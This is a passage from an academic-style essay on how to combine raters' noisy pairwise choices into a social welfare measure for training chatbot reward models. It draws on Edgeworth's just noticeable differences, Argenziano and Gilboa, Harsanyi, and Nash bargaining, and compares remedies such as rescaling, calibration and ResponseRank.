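| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both together | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects welfare, so taking two units from Person 4 and giving two to Person 1 doesn't affect it either. The same argument works for any two people and any starting point, so only the total matters.

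Ng and Singer (1990), in *An argument for utilitarianism*, argue that a society of people who overlook small differences can still link changes together in this way, because the social indifference in the proof is exact. Many differences too small to notice can add up to a large one, but each change in the proof leaves welfare exactly the same, so any number of them does too.

The axiom already assumes the equality that Edgeworth couldn't prove, though it looks modest because it only puts gains that people notice above losses that they don't. It applies to any half of the population, and we would have no reason to accept that if one person's barely noticeable step mattered ten times as much as another's.

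### A threshold for each person

*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) starts from a model of imperfect perception that Duncan Luce published in 1956. Luce observed that a coffee drinker can't taste the difference that one grain of sugar makes, however many grains are already in the cup. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would be indifferent between any two amounts of sugar. In Luce's model, a person prefers x to y only when u(x) − u(y) is larger than δ, the just noticeable difference in utility. Dividing the person's utilities by δ gives a scale on which each unit is one just noticeable difference.

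In Argenziano and Gilboa's model, society also has a threshold, δ₀. Their main axiom, Consistency, requires that when only one person's consumption changes, society prefers the change if and only if that person does.

Suppose Ana's utility rises by slightly more than her threshold. She notices, so society must notice, and its utility rises by more than δ₀. If her utility rises by her threshold or less, neither she nor society notices. Since the scales are continuous, a rise of exactly one threshold for Ana must raise society's utility by exactly δ₀. The same is true for Cleo, whatever Ana has. If Ana goes up three steps and Cleo two, society's utility therefore goes up by 5δ₀. For allocations that differ by whole numbers of steps for each person, this gives

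u₀(x) = c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁(x₁) + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ(xₙ)

where xᵢ is what person i receives and c is a constant. Argenziano and Gilboa call this weighted utilitarianism, because each person's weight is inversely proportional to his or her threshold. Ng points out that it is the same rule as his unweighted sum, since he has already divided each person's utilities by the threshold.

The rule fits some common moral judgements. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that a disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres between the parking space and the door, while other drivers may not. A starving person notices what ten cents can buy, but someone who spends $500 a day won't notice one dollar more. Counting noticeable differences therefore favours reserved parking and progressive taxes, without separately assuming whose needs matter most.

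Without the "only if" in Consistency, society could give some people more weight than others, or use a formula that isn't a sum. Argenziano and Gilboa defend the "only if" by treating a difference that a person can't notice as too small for society to worry about. But a planner may know that a change too small for Cleo to notice is good for her, and it isn't obvious why the planner should ignore it. If society notices every difference, Argenziano and Gilboa need another assumption, Edgeworth's principle that society is indifferent about who gains one just noticeable difference.

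Ng adds that Consistency is compelling only if people care solely about their own consumption and share no public goods. A chatbot that everyone uses is like a public good, because a developer can't change its answers for Ana and leave Cleo's as they were. Ng would hold other people's utilities fixed instead of their consumption. He thinks this extends the result to public goods, but accepts that consumer choices alone would no longer be enough to apply it.

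### Choice scores as noticeable differences

Psychologists usually define a just noticeable difference as one that a person detects 75% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks the better option 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1, when the score gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Ana's scores for W and B are 2 apart, so her range is about 1.8 just noticeable differences. Cleo's scores are 1 apart, so her range is about 0.9.

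Raw choice scores convert to just noticeable differences at the same rate for every rater, so adding up either measure across people ranks sure outcomes in the same order. Adding up the scores is therefore close to Edgeworth's rule, with reliable choices in place of perceivable pleasures, and Edgeworth is a better source than Harsanyi for defending the sum.

But applying a sharp threshold to a smooth choice curve ignores weaker preferences. Ana picks M over W 73% of the time and B over M 73% of the time, so at a 75% threshold she notices neither step, though she notices the full step from W to B. Cleo notices none of the three differences. Suppose Ana moves from W to B while Cleo moves from B to W. By Ng's criterion, welfare in this two-person society has risen, because Ana notices her gain and Cleo doesn't notice her loss. Yet Cleo has gone from her best outcome to her worst, and she would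 choose to go back 73% of the time.

At a 60% threshold, Cleo would notice her loss, and the criterion would no longer apply. The sum would still favour Ana, because her range contains twice as many noticeable steps as Cleo's at every threshold. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest using a series of thresholds, each with its own version of Consistency, to extend their sum to changes smaller than one step. They would also need axioms to connect the scales for different thresholds. If everyone's choices follow the logistic curve, the scales are already connected, because they differ only in their unit.

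The connection fails when people's choice curves have different shapes. Suppose Hal has the same scores as Ana but presses the wrong button 10% of the time, however large the difference between the options. The table shows how many just-noticeable differences lie between W and B for each rater.

| Threshold | Ana | Cleo | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
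| 85% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Hal never picks any option more than 90% of the time, so at a 95% threshold he has no noticeable differences and counts for nothing, even though he counts for more than Cleo at an 85% threshold. Experimenters chose 75% as a convention for studying perception, and it would be odd if that convention affected whose interests count for more.

### The argument in three premises

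The case for adding choice scores as they stand needs three premises:

- A barely noticeable gain matters equally, whoever receives it.
- The noise in people's choices reflects how sensitive they are to the options, and not haste, expertise or the interface.
- A just noticeable difference is worth the same to a person across all kinds of options.

If all three are true, a score gap measures how much a person gains, in a unit that is the same for everyone.

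### Does a barely noticeable gain matter equally to everyone?

Edgeworth's argument for equal steps doesn't carry over from one person to two. It depends on the same person perceiving both increases and being able to say if one is more pleasant, but nobody perceives both Ana's increase and Cleo's. Edgeworth saw that he needed a new axiom to compare people, but thought it no more mysterious than the one about a single person. He also admitted that physicists don't use the smallest perceivable difference as a unit. The same rise in temperature may feel different to different organs of the body, but a physicist would still call it the same rise.

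The examples about parking and taxes support the premise less than they seem to. We already think the walk matters more to the disabled driver because it is painful or exhausting, and this driver also happens to notice more of it. To test the premise, we need a case in which the person who notices more is not the person to whom the outcome matters more. For example, a runner and a frail passenger might both want the last seat on a bus. The runner has trained for years to judge her own effort and might notice many small differences between standing and sitting, while the frail passenger might notice only that sitting is bearable and standing is not. Counting noticeable differences would then give the seat to the runner.

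Arrow (1963), in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, objected that a rule like Edgeworth's gives more to people merely because they are more sensitive. Suppose a planner divides 100 francs between Ana and Cleo. Both value money at the square root of the amount, but Ana's temperature is half of Cleo's, so each unit of value adds twice as much to her choice score. The planner maximises 2√a + √c, where a is Ana's share and c is Cleo's, and so gives Ana 80 francs and Cleo 20.

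Edgeworth had reached and accepted the same kind of conclusion. He compared the problem to sharing fuel among engines of different efficiency, and held that "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means and more pleasure". He made an exception for famine, when severe hunger outweighs any refined pleasure and shares should be nearly equal. With further assumptions about heredity, he also inferred that people below a certain capacity should have no children, though he warned that such rules were very abstract and would need changes in practice.

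Ng thinks critics who find utilitarian sums unfair are misapplying a sound intuition about income. An extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, but a sum of utilities already counts this, so giving extra weight to the utilities of the badly off would count it twice. On this view, if Ana really gets more out of each franc, she should have more francs. This is consistent, but it doesn't justify her larger share in the example, where she and Cleo get exactly the same value from money. Ana receives four times as much only because her choices are less noisy.

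Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a version of this objection. Two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary, must be divided between a connoisseur and a layperson. The connoisseur notices many more differences between the bottles, so Edgeworth's rule gives him the better one. They agree that this seems unfair, especially if he developed his taste because he could afford good wine. They think it seems unfair because the layperson could learn too. In their two-period model, drinking good wine in the first period makes a person more sensitive to it in the second. A planner who counts noticeable differences over both periods may therefore give the layperson some good wine now, so that both people can appreciate it later.

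This reply works only for people who can learn. A layperson who can't refine his palate would get the ordinary wine in every period, and the model implies that this is right. It may be right if he enjoys the exquisite wine no more than the ordinary one, but we can't conclude that from his failure to tell them apart.

### What the noise is evidence of

Suppose a trained taster and a novice get the same pleasure from a good bottle of wine over dinner, and the same smaller pleasure from an ordinary one. When they have to choose after a single sip, the taster picks the good bottle 95% of the time and the novice 62% of the time. The gap between the two bottles' scores is 2.9 for the taster and 0.5 for the novice, or about 2.7 and 0.4 just noticeable differences. A planner who adds up scores to decide who gets the one good bottle will treat the taster's gain as six times the novice's.

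Edgeworth's rule, as he stated it, would treat the two gains as equal because he counted perceivable steps in pleasure, and the taster and the novice feel the same pleasure. They differ only in how well they can identify a bottle from a sip. A course in wine tasting could raise the novice's score gap to 2.9, and the planner would then record a large gain in welfare even though she enjoyed the wine no more than before.

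Fatigue can cause the same error. Suppose a woman with a chronic illness compares two chatbot answers about her medication at the end of a night shift. She cares a lot about getting the safer answer, but she is so tired that she picks it only 65% of the time. A rested student with no personal interest in the subject picks it 90% of the time. The safer answer leads by 0.6 just noticeable differences for the woman and by 2 for the student, so the student has more than three times her influence on the total.

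Noisy choices sometimes do reflect how little a person has to gain. Someone who has lost their sense of smell will probably confuse the two wines and also get less pleasure from the good one. A defender of the rule could therefore ask for better measurements. Ng thinks that market data are usually too coarse for these comparisons and that researchers may need experiments. If raters were rested and had tried each option long enough to know how much they liked it, the novice might choose the good bottle as reliably as the taster, and the premise would be much more plausible. But annotators who compare chatbot answers seldom work under these conditions.

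### Does the unit stay the same?

Even for one person, it isn't clear that all just noticeable differences are equally large. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* raises this doubt about Gustav Fechner's scales of sensation by questioning how anyone could know that the step from weightlessness to a barely noticeable weight feels as large as the step from that weight to a barely heavier one. Fechner's law that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus depends on these steps being equal.

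Argenziano and Gilboa explain elsewhere that under Weber's law, just noticeable differences are constant on a logarithmic scale, so whether a person notices a change depends on its size relative to what is already there. The donor who compared medical projects chose this way, so going from 10 cures to about 21 is one just noticeable difference for her, and so is going from 100 to about 214. If we count those steps equally, curing 11 more people is worth as much as curing 114 more, even though every cure matters equally to her.

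One of Ng's own examples shows how poorly choice frequencies can measure intensity. He compares three situations: your present one, the same one with a harmless ant bite, and being thrown into boiling water. He suggests that the step from the bite to the boiling water is many thousands of times larger than the step from no bite to the bite. But people reliably choose no bite over the bite, and the bite over the boiling water, so choice frequencies can't reflect the difference, just as they couldn't with the extra cent and the thousands of dollars.

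An experimenter could try to count the steps between the ant bite and the boiling water by finding a series of intermediate pains, each barely worse than the one before. But the count may depend on which comparisons we use. Leonard Savage's boy always picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one, so the two must be many just noticeable differences apart when compared directly. If we count by way of the pony, they are only 0.15 just noticeable differences apart.

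### What to do about lotteries

Edgeworth's principle, Ng's criterion and Consistency all concern outcomes rather than gambles. This can be an advantage. Finn dislikes risk, and some utilitarians would say that his dislike shouldn't affect how much his gains count. It doesn't if the planner measures gains by noticeable differences. But this method ranks only sure outcomes, so the planner needs a further premise to rank lotteries.

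The planner could choose the lottery with the largest expected number of just noticeable differences. Argenziano and Gilboa tend towards this rule when they suggest that society might "collect" these differences across people, periods and possible states of the world. But converting scores into noticeable differences doesn't change their spacing, so this planner still chooses a gamble over M even when two people like Ben would both choose M.

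Ng says that caution about income is rational because extra money is worth less to someone who already has a lot. This can't explain Ben's caution, because his two steps are equal on the scale of noticeable differences. The planner could call Ben irrational, but that is a claim about how people should gamble, which doesn't follow from any fact about what they notice.

The planner also cannot add Harsanyi's premises to Argenziano and Gilboa's. Harsanyi's society satisfies the vNM axioms, so if it is indifferent between W and M and between M and B, it must be indifferent between W and B. In Argenziano and Gilboa's model, society is indifferent to any difference below the affected person's threshold for noticing. With a 75% threshold, society is indifferent between W and M and between M and B when only Ana's outcome changes, but it prefers B to W. To satisfy Harsanyi's premises, the planner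 has to give up Consistency and assume directly that one just noticeable difference is worth the same to society whoever gains it.

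## Remedies and what each one corrects

A planner who doesn't accept the just noticeable difference as a common unit can change the questions raters answer, rescale their scores, or combine the scores by a rule other than addition. A remedy corrects the shape if it puts Ben's M four-fifths of the way from W to B. It corrects the unit if Ana's more consistent choices no longer give her more weight than Cleo.

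### Asking about lotteries

The most direct way to correct the shape is to repeat the standard gamble, adjusting the chance p of B until Ben chooses the gamble over M half the time. If he splits his choices evenly only when he is indifferent, this value of p is his vNM utility for M.

Ben gambles 37% of the time when p is 50%, 58% of the time when p is 90%, and half the time when p is 80%. Doubling his temperature would change the first two figures to 43% and 54% but leave the third unchanged. Hal presses the wrong button 10% of the time, but he still splits his choices evenly when he is indifferent. The method also works under other noise models, as long as people pick the option they prefer more than half the time.

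The method requires more choices at a higher temperature. Near the even split, raising p by 1 percentage point makes Ben gamble only about 0.7 points more often. To estimate his utility for M with a standard error of 0.05, the interviewer needs about 220 choices, or four times as many if Ben's temperature doubles. Each further outcome needs its own series of choices, and a chatbot can give far more answers than anyone could ask about.

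It takes less work to keep Ben's choice scores and use lotteries only to estimate the curve φ that turns them into vNM utilities. Suppose φ(t) is proportional to 1 − b^(−t), as it is for Ben. Since M's score is halfway between those of W and B, b equals p/(1 − p) at the even split. For Ben this is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the analyst can then convert all his other scores. This works only if the same curve fits every kind of outcome. It will fail if Ben's scores exaggerate differences in spelling and understate differences in medical safety.

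The method also fails if Ben's choices aren't evenly split when he is indifferent. Suppose he overlooks the gamble 10% of the time and keeps M. His choices now split evenly when p is 87%, so the interviewer overestimates his utility for M. If his temperature halved, the figure would be 84%, so the estimate depends on his temperature after all. Swapping the two options' positions on the screen corrects for a habit of picking the one on the left, but not for a habit of picking the one that is easier to read.

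A person who violates the vNM axioms has no single utility for the interviewer to find. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting M for certain and an 80% chance of B, and also between a 25% chance of M and a 15% chance of B, where each gamble otherwise gives W. The first answer gives M a utility of 0.8, and the second gives 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. This is the common ratio effect. Repeating the questions would only measure the two incompatible numbers more precisely. The interviewer can point out the conflict and ask the person to reconsider, or report both numbers.

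Even perfect answers correct only the shape, because the interviewer still chooses the numbers for W and B.

### Setting everyone's range to 0–1

The simplest way to remove temperature is to rescale each rater's choice scores:

(s(x) − s(worst)) / (s(best) − s(worst))

Each score is a value divided by the rater's temperature, plus a constant. Subtracting the rater's lowest score from each score removes the constant, and dividing the results by the gap between the rater's highest and lowest scores removes the temperature. Ana's scores of 0, 1 and 2 and Cleo's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 both become 0, 0.5 and 1, so they count equally. But Ben's scores also become 0, 0.5 and 1, and a planner who adds up these rescaled scores for two people like Ben still chooses a gamble that both would reject.

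Rescaling has a stronger justification when the planner starts with vNM utilities. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice lead to a single rule, which rescales each person's vNM utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. The main change to Arrow's axioms is that social preferences can depend on how intense people's preferences are.

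Karni and Weymark (2024) derive the same rule in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* by adding one axiom, Impartiality, to Harsanyi's. Suppose a policy raises Ana's utility by 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, lowers Cleo's by 0.3, and leaves everyone else indifferent. Impartiality requires society to be indifferent too. By Harsanyi's theorem, the policy changes society's utility by 0.3 times Ana's weight minus 0.3 times Cleo's. This change must be zero, so the two weights must be equal. The same argument applies to every pair of people, provided their preferences differ enough.

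Karni and Weymark say explicitly that the comparison between people is a moral assumption. They treat everyone as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". A planner who thinks Cleo has less at stake than Ana therefore shouldn't rescale. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that economists have criticised scaling utilities from 0 to 1 almost as often as they have proposed it.

The result also depends on which outcomes set the ends of the scale. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by Pearce in which a planner chooses between x and y for five children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only outcomes that set the scale, each of the four gains 1 from x and the fifth loses 1, so x wins. If the scale also includes outcomes in which one of the other children dies,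 the extra toy might be worth only 0.001 to each of the four, and y would win easily.

Including these outcomes might not help if the planner uses choice scores. Suppose each of the four children picks 1,001 toys over 1,000 in 98% of comparisons, a score gap of 4, and picks 1,000 toys over death in 99.8%, a gap of about 6. The extra toy accounts for 40% of each child's range. The four children gain 1.6 in total from x, while the fifth can lose at most 1, so the planner chooses x.

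Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose Ana and Gus must share a chatbot answer. Ana prefers x and Gus prefers y, so after rescaling, x and y each have a total utility of 1. Then the chatbot offers a third answer, z. Ana puts z as far below y as y is below x, so y rises to 0.5 for her. Gus puts z at 0.9, just below y. Adding z therefore raises y's total to 1.5 and leaves x's at 1, even though both people prefer y to z. *Quantifying Inefficiency (2024)* traces this objection to Arrow in 1951, and describes an alternative that sets the scale after removing any option that is worse for everyone than some other option. That would remove z and restore the tie, but it would also discard the evidence that Ana's preference for x over y is moderate.

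Peitler and Schlag's example of a monopolist shows how rescaling can affect policy. If the monopolist can set separate prices, it charges students $20 and adults $35. If it must charge everyone the same, it charges $30. Consumers gain $71,250 in total under separate prices and $82,500 under a single price, so a planner using the usual measure of consumer surplus would choose the single price. A planner could instead scale each group's gains from 0 to 1, where 1 is what the group would gain if the good were free. Moving to a single price would then lower the students' figure from 0.25 to 0.06 and raise the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33. This planner would prefer separate prices if the groups were equally large, but a single price if students made up less than about 29% of consumers.

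### Calibrating each rater

Another approach is to learn how each rater uses a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses PRISM, a public collection of chatbot conversations in which people rated answers from 0 to 100. Raj first trains a shared reward model, r, on everyone's choices, then predicts rater j's rating of an answer x as

α_j × r(x) + β_j

The slope α_j is the number of rating points that rater j gives for one unit of reward, and the offset β_j is the rating they give an answer with zero reward. A line fitted to a few ratings can be badly wrong. Raj therefore moves each rater's slope and offset towards the average, and moves them further when the rater's data are less reliable.

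Across 1,394 raters, a single line for everyone had a typical error of 25.5 rating points. Raj's individual lines reduced this by 8.58%, to 23.3. The offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and adjusting the slopes as well added about one percentage point to the reduction. The method needs at least five ratings per person to be worthwhile. It reduced the error by only 0.47% on a data set in which annotators gave ordered categories instead of numerical ratings.

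Raj's calibration doesn't correct the shape, because a linear rescaling doesn't change the relative spacing of the outcomes. If r puts M halfway between W and B, the calibrated scores also put M halfway for every rater, including Ben.

It doesn't correct the unit either. Every rater's line takes the same r as its input, so adding up the calibrated scores gives r multiplied by the sum of the slopes, plus a constant. As long as that sum is positive, the total ranks answers exactly as r did. If pooling gave Ana too much influence on r, she has the same influence on the total's ranking. Raj similarly notes that a line with a positive slope can't change which of two answers the model predicts an individual rater will prefer, and accuracy stayed at 68.34%.

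The slopes would matter if a developer could give different raters different answers and had to decide whose to improve first. But a steep slope may mean that someone uses more of the rating scale, has more at stake, or agrees more with the shared reward model. Raj finds that the variation in slopes on PRISM comes mainly from differences in values between raters, so a developer can't treat it as just a difference in rating habits.

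### Inferring strength from other signals

People often decide faster when they have a clear preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses signals like this to learn preference strength without the extra work of asking annotators for it. Because some people read slowly, the method can compare response times within a single annotator's data. It uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't assume that a choice that takes 10 seconds is ten times weaker than one that takes 1 second.

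Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1 second and another in 2 seconds. Let d₁ and d₂ be the reward model's predicted differences between the chosen and rejected answers. Training adjusts the model to increase

e^(d₁)/(e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂)/(e^(d₂) + 1)

which favours a larger difference for the faster choice and positive differences for both. With only one choice, the expression becomes e^(d)/(e^(d) + 1), the Bradley-Terry formula.

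In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as a standard Bradley-Terry model to perform equally well, and its score gaps followed the true utility differences more closely. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it on MultiPref, a collection of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Real response times worked poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair. Labelling preferences as "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. Agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair was the best signal, and it raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

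Data on how often annotators agree can improve a reward model's predictions, but it doesn't measure how much a choice matters. Annotators may all agree about spelling and disagree about medical advice. Data on how quickly people choose has the same limitation, because people take 6 cents over 5 cents immediately but may think for weeks about a career.

Kaufmann and colleagues motivate their method with an AI system that has to choose between a safe action and one that usually turns out well but is occasionally disastrous. They argue that the system needs information about how strongly people prefer each outcome. But Ben and Dora could choose between sure outcomes equally fast and still want the AI system to act differently, because their attitudes to risk differ. ResponseRank may therefore bring scores closer to strength of preference, but it doesn't give them the shape of vNM utilities.

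Comparing Ana's choices only with her other choices doesn't put her scores in the same unit as Cleo's, so it can't show whether her strongest preference matters more than Cleo's. Agreement between annotators can't show this either, because it describes the group as a whole.

### Bending the rewards

A developer can also apply a nonlinear function to the rewards. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) address the problem that a very helpful but dangerous answer can have the same total reward as a moderately helpful, safe one. They choose a threshold for the harmlessness reward. Below it, they double the distance from the threshold, and above it, they replace the distance d with the logarithm of d + 1. A bad score therefore lowers the total reward more, and improving an already good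 score raises it less.

The researchers trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, one with the curve and one without, and had a larger model judge the answers. The version with the curve won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, excluding ties, which made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons. The results depended heavily on the details of the curve. When the researchers kept the logarithm but stopped doubling the low scores, the helpfulness figure fell to 7%.

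Economists use such curves to describe a person's aversion to risk, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose theirs by trying several settings and keeping the one with the highest average win rate. No rater had said anything about risk. The table shows what happens if a planner applies the same curve to each rater's choice scores, with the threshold at M.

| Rater | Scores of W, M, B relative to M | After the curve | M's position between W and B | Position on the vNM scale |
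|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 0, 0.69 | 74% | 50% |
| Ben | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 0, 0.69 | 74% | 80% |
| Cleo | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −1, 0, 0.41 | 71% | 50% |
| Dora | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 0, 0.69 | 74% | 20% |

The curve happens to be nearly right for Ben, but it makes the scores worse for the other three. It also gives Ana's and Cleo's scores different shapes, although their vNM utilities are the same, because a fixed curve bends larger scores more. Differences in temperature now affect the shape of the scores as well as their unit. Moving the threshold would change all these positions again, and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero that the planner could use to place it.

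A developer may have good reasons to be especially cautious about harm, such as the law or the interests of people who never rated anything. The curve is then a policy rather than an estimate of what raters want, and the developer should defend it directly.

### Nash bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargaining that needs no common unit. The planner picks a fallback, which is what everyone gets if they cannot agree, and measures each person's gain over it. The planner then chooses the option with the largest product of gains. If Cleo's temperature doubles, all her score gains halve, which halves the product for every option and leaves the ranking the same. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment (2024)* uses this property to combine the rewards of several groups of people when training a language model. The result still depends on which fallback the planner picks.

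The shape of the scale still matters. Suppose two people can either each get M or toss a coin for who gets B and who gets W. The fallback is W for both. For both people, M is 60% of the way from W to B in choice scores, but 40% of the way in vNM utilities because they enjoy risk.

| | M for both | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's expected choice score | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product of expected scores | 0.36 | 0.25 |
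| Each person's expected vNM utility | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Product of expected utilities | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A planner who multiplies scores gives both people M, although both would prefer the coin toss. With vNM utilities, the planner would choose the toss.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process? (2026)* gives an example in which the shape of two people's utility functions affects how they divide a pie. The first person's utility is x, his share of the pie, and the second's is the square root of her share, 1 − x. The rule maximizes the product of their utilities, x√(1 − x), which gives him two-thirds of the pie and the more risk-averse person only a third. Rescaling either person's utilities doesn't change this division, because her utility is still curved. Choice scores can fail to reflect such differences in attitude to risk at all. If both people's scores rose in proportion to their shares,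 the rule would divide the pie equally whatever their attitudes to risk.

Risk aversion isn't always a disadvantage in bargaining. Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that its effect can differ when the outcomes are risky.

Nash's rule also conflicts with Harsanyi's premise that the planner satisfies the vNM axioms, even when the planner uses true vNM utilities. In the coin-toss example, giving B to one person and W to the other has a product of zero, whoever gets B. A toss between these two arrangements has a product of 0.25, so the rule ranks the toss higher. A planner who satisfies the axioms would never strictly prefer a toss between two equally good options to either one. Someone who thinks the toss is fairer may welcome this result, but can't then use Harsanyi's theorem to justify the rule.

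### Voting

A voting rule can ignore the size of score differences. If each rater votes once for the option they usually pick, Ana's vote counts as much as Cleo's, and only the order of Ben's scores for W, M and B matters. However, the planner loses all information about how strong the raters' preferences are. In Pearce's example, four children who vote for an extra toy outvote the child who will die.

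The planner also has to know what each rater usually picks, which a single noisy choice may not reveal. Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't multiply gains despite its name, uses win rates among randomly chosen annotators instead of a reward model, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty (2026)* explains. If Ana and Cleo disagree, Ana therefore still gets her way because her choices are more consistent, whereas a vote between their usual choices would be a tie.

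Win rates can also misrepresent attitudes to risk. If every user is like Ben, a model that answers B 60% of the time and W 40% of the time wins about 55% of comparisons with a model that always answers M. Yet every user would prefer the model that always answers M. A vote can avoid this mistake if people know how often each model gives each answer and vote on the models as lotteries.

### What each remedy corrects

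The table applies the two tests to each remedy. "Unit" means only that temperature no longer affects how much a person counts. The planner may still not know how much each person has at stake.

| Remedy | Corrects | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery questions | Shape | They take many choices, and people may violate the vNM axioms |
| Choice scores rescaled to 0–1 | Unit | The result depends on the best and worst options included |
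| vNM utilities rescaled to 0–1 and added | Both | The planner must assume that everyone's range matters equally |
| Raj's calibration | Neither | All raters keep the shape and ranking of the shared reward model |
| ResponseRank | Neither | Fast or unanimous choices may concern trivial differences |
| A developer's curve | Neither | The attitude to risk is the developer's own |
| Nash bargaining with choice scores | Unit | It can reject a lottery that everyone prefers |
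| Nash bargaining with vNM utilities | Both | Society's preferences violate the vNM axioms |
| One vote per rater on sure outcomes | Neither, but avoids both scales | It ignores intensity and doesn't rank lotteries |
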